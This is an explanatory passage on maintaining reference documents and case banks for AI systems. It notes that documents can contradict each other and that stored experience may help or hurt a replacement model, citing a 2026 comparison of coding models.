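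Documents don't come to contain the system's mistakes unless someone adds its answers to the collection. But someone does have to maintain them, because they can be incomplete or contradict one another. Xu and colleagues found that the official reference for Todoist, a task-list app, and two tools that connect to it differ on whether priority 1 or 4 is the highest. A hospital can revise its manual on the day a rule changes, whereas the outcome of a new case may not be known for months.

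Chain of thought has no store to maintain, but a prompt that suits one model may not suit its replacement. A case bank may not suit the new model either. *REM* (2026) compared five coding models and found that stored experience helped the mid-level ones but made the strongest ones worse, though it ran each model only once in each condition. Whenever the hospital changes its model, it should test the new one with and without the cases.
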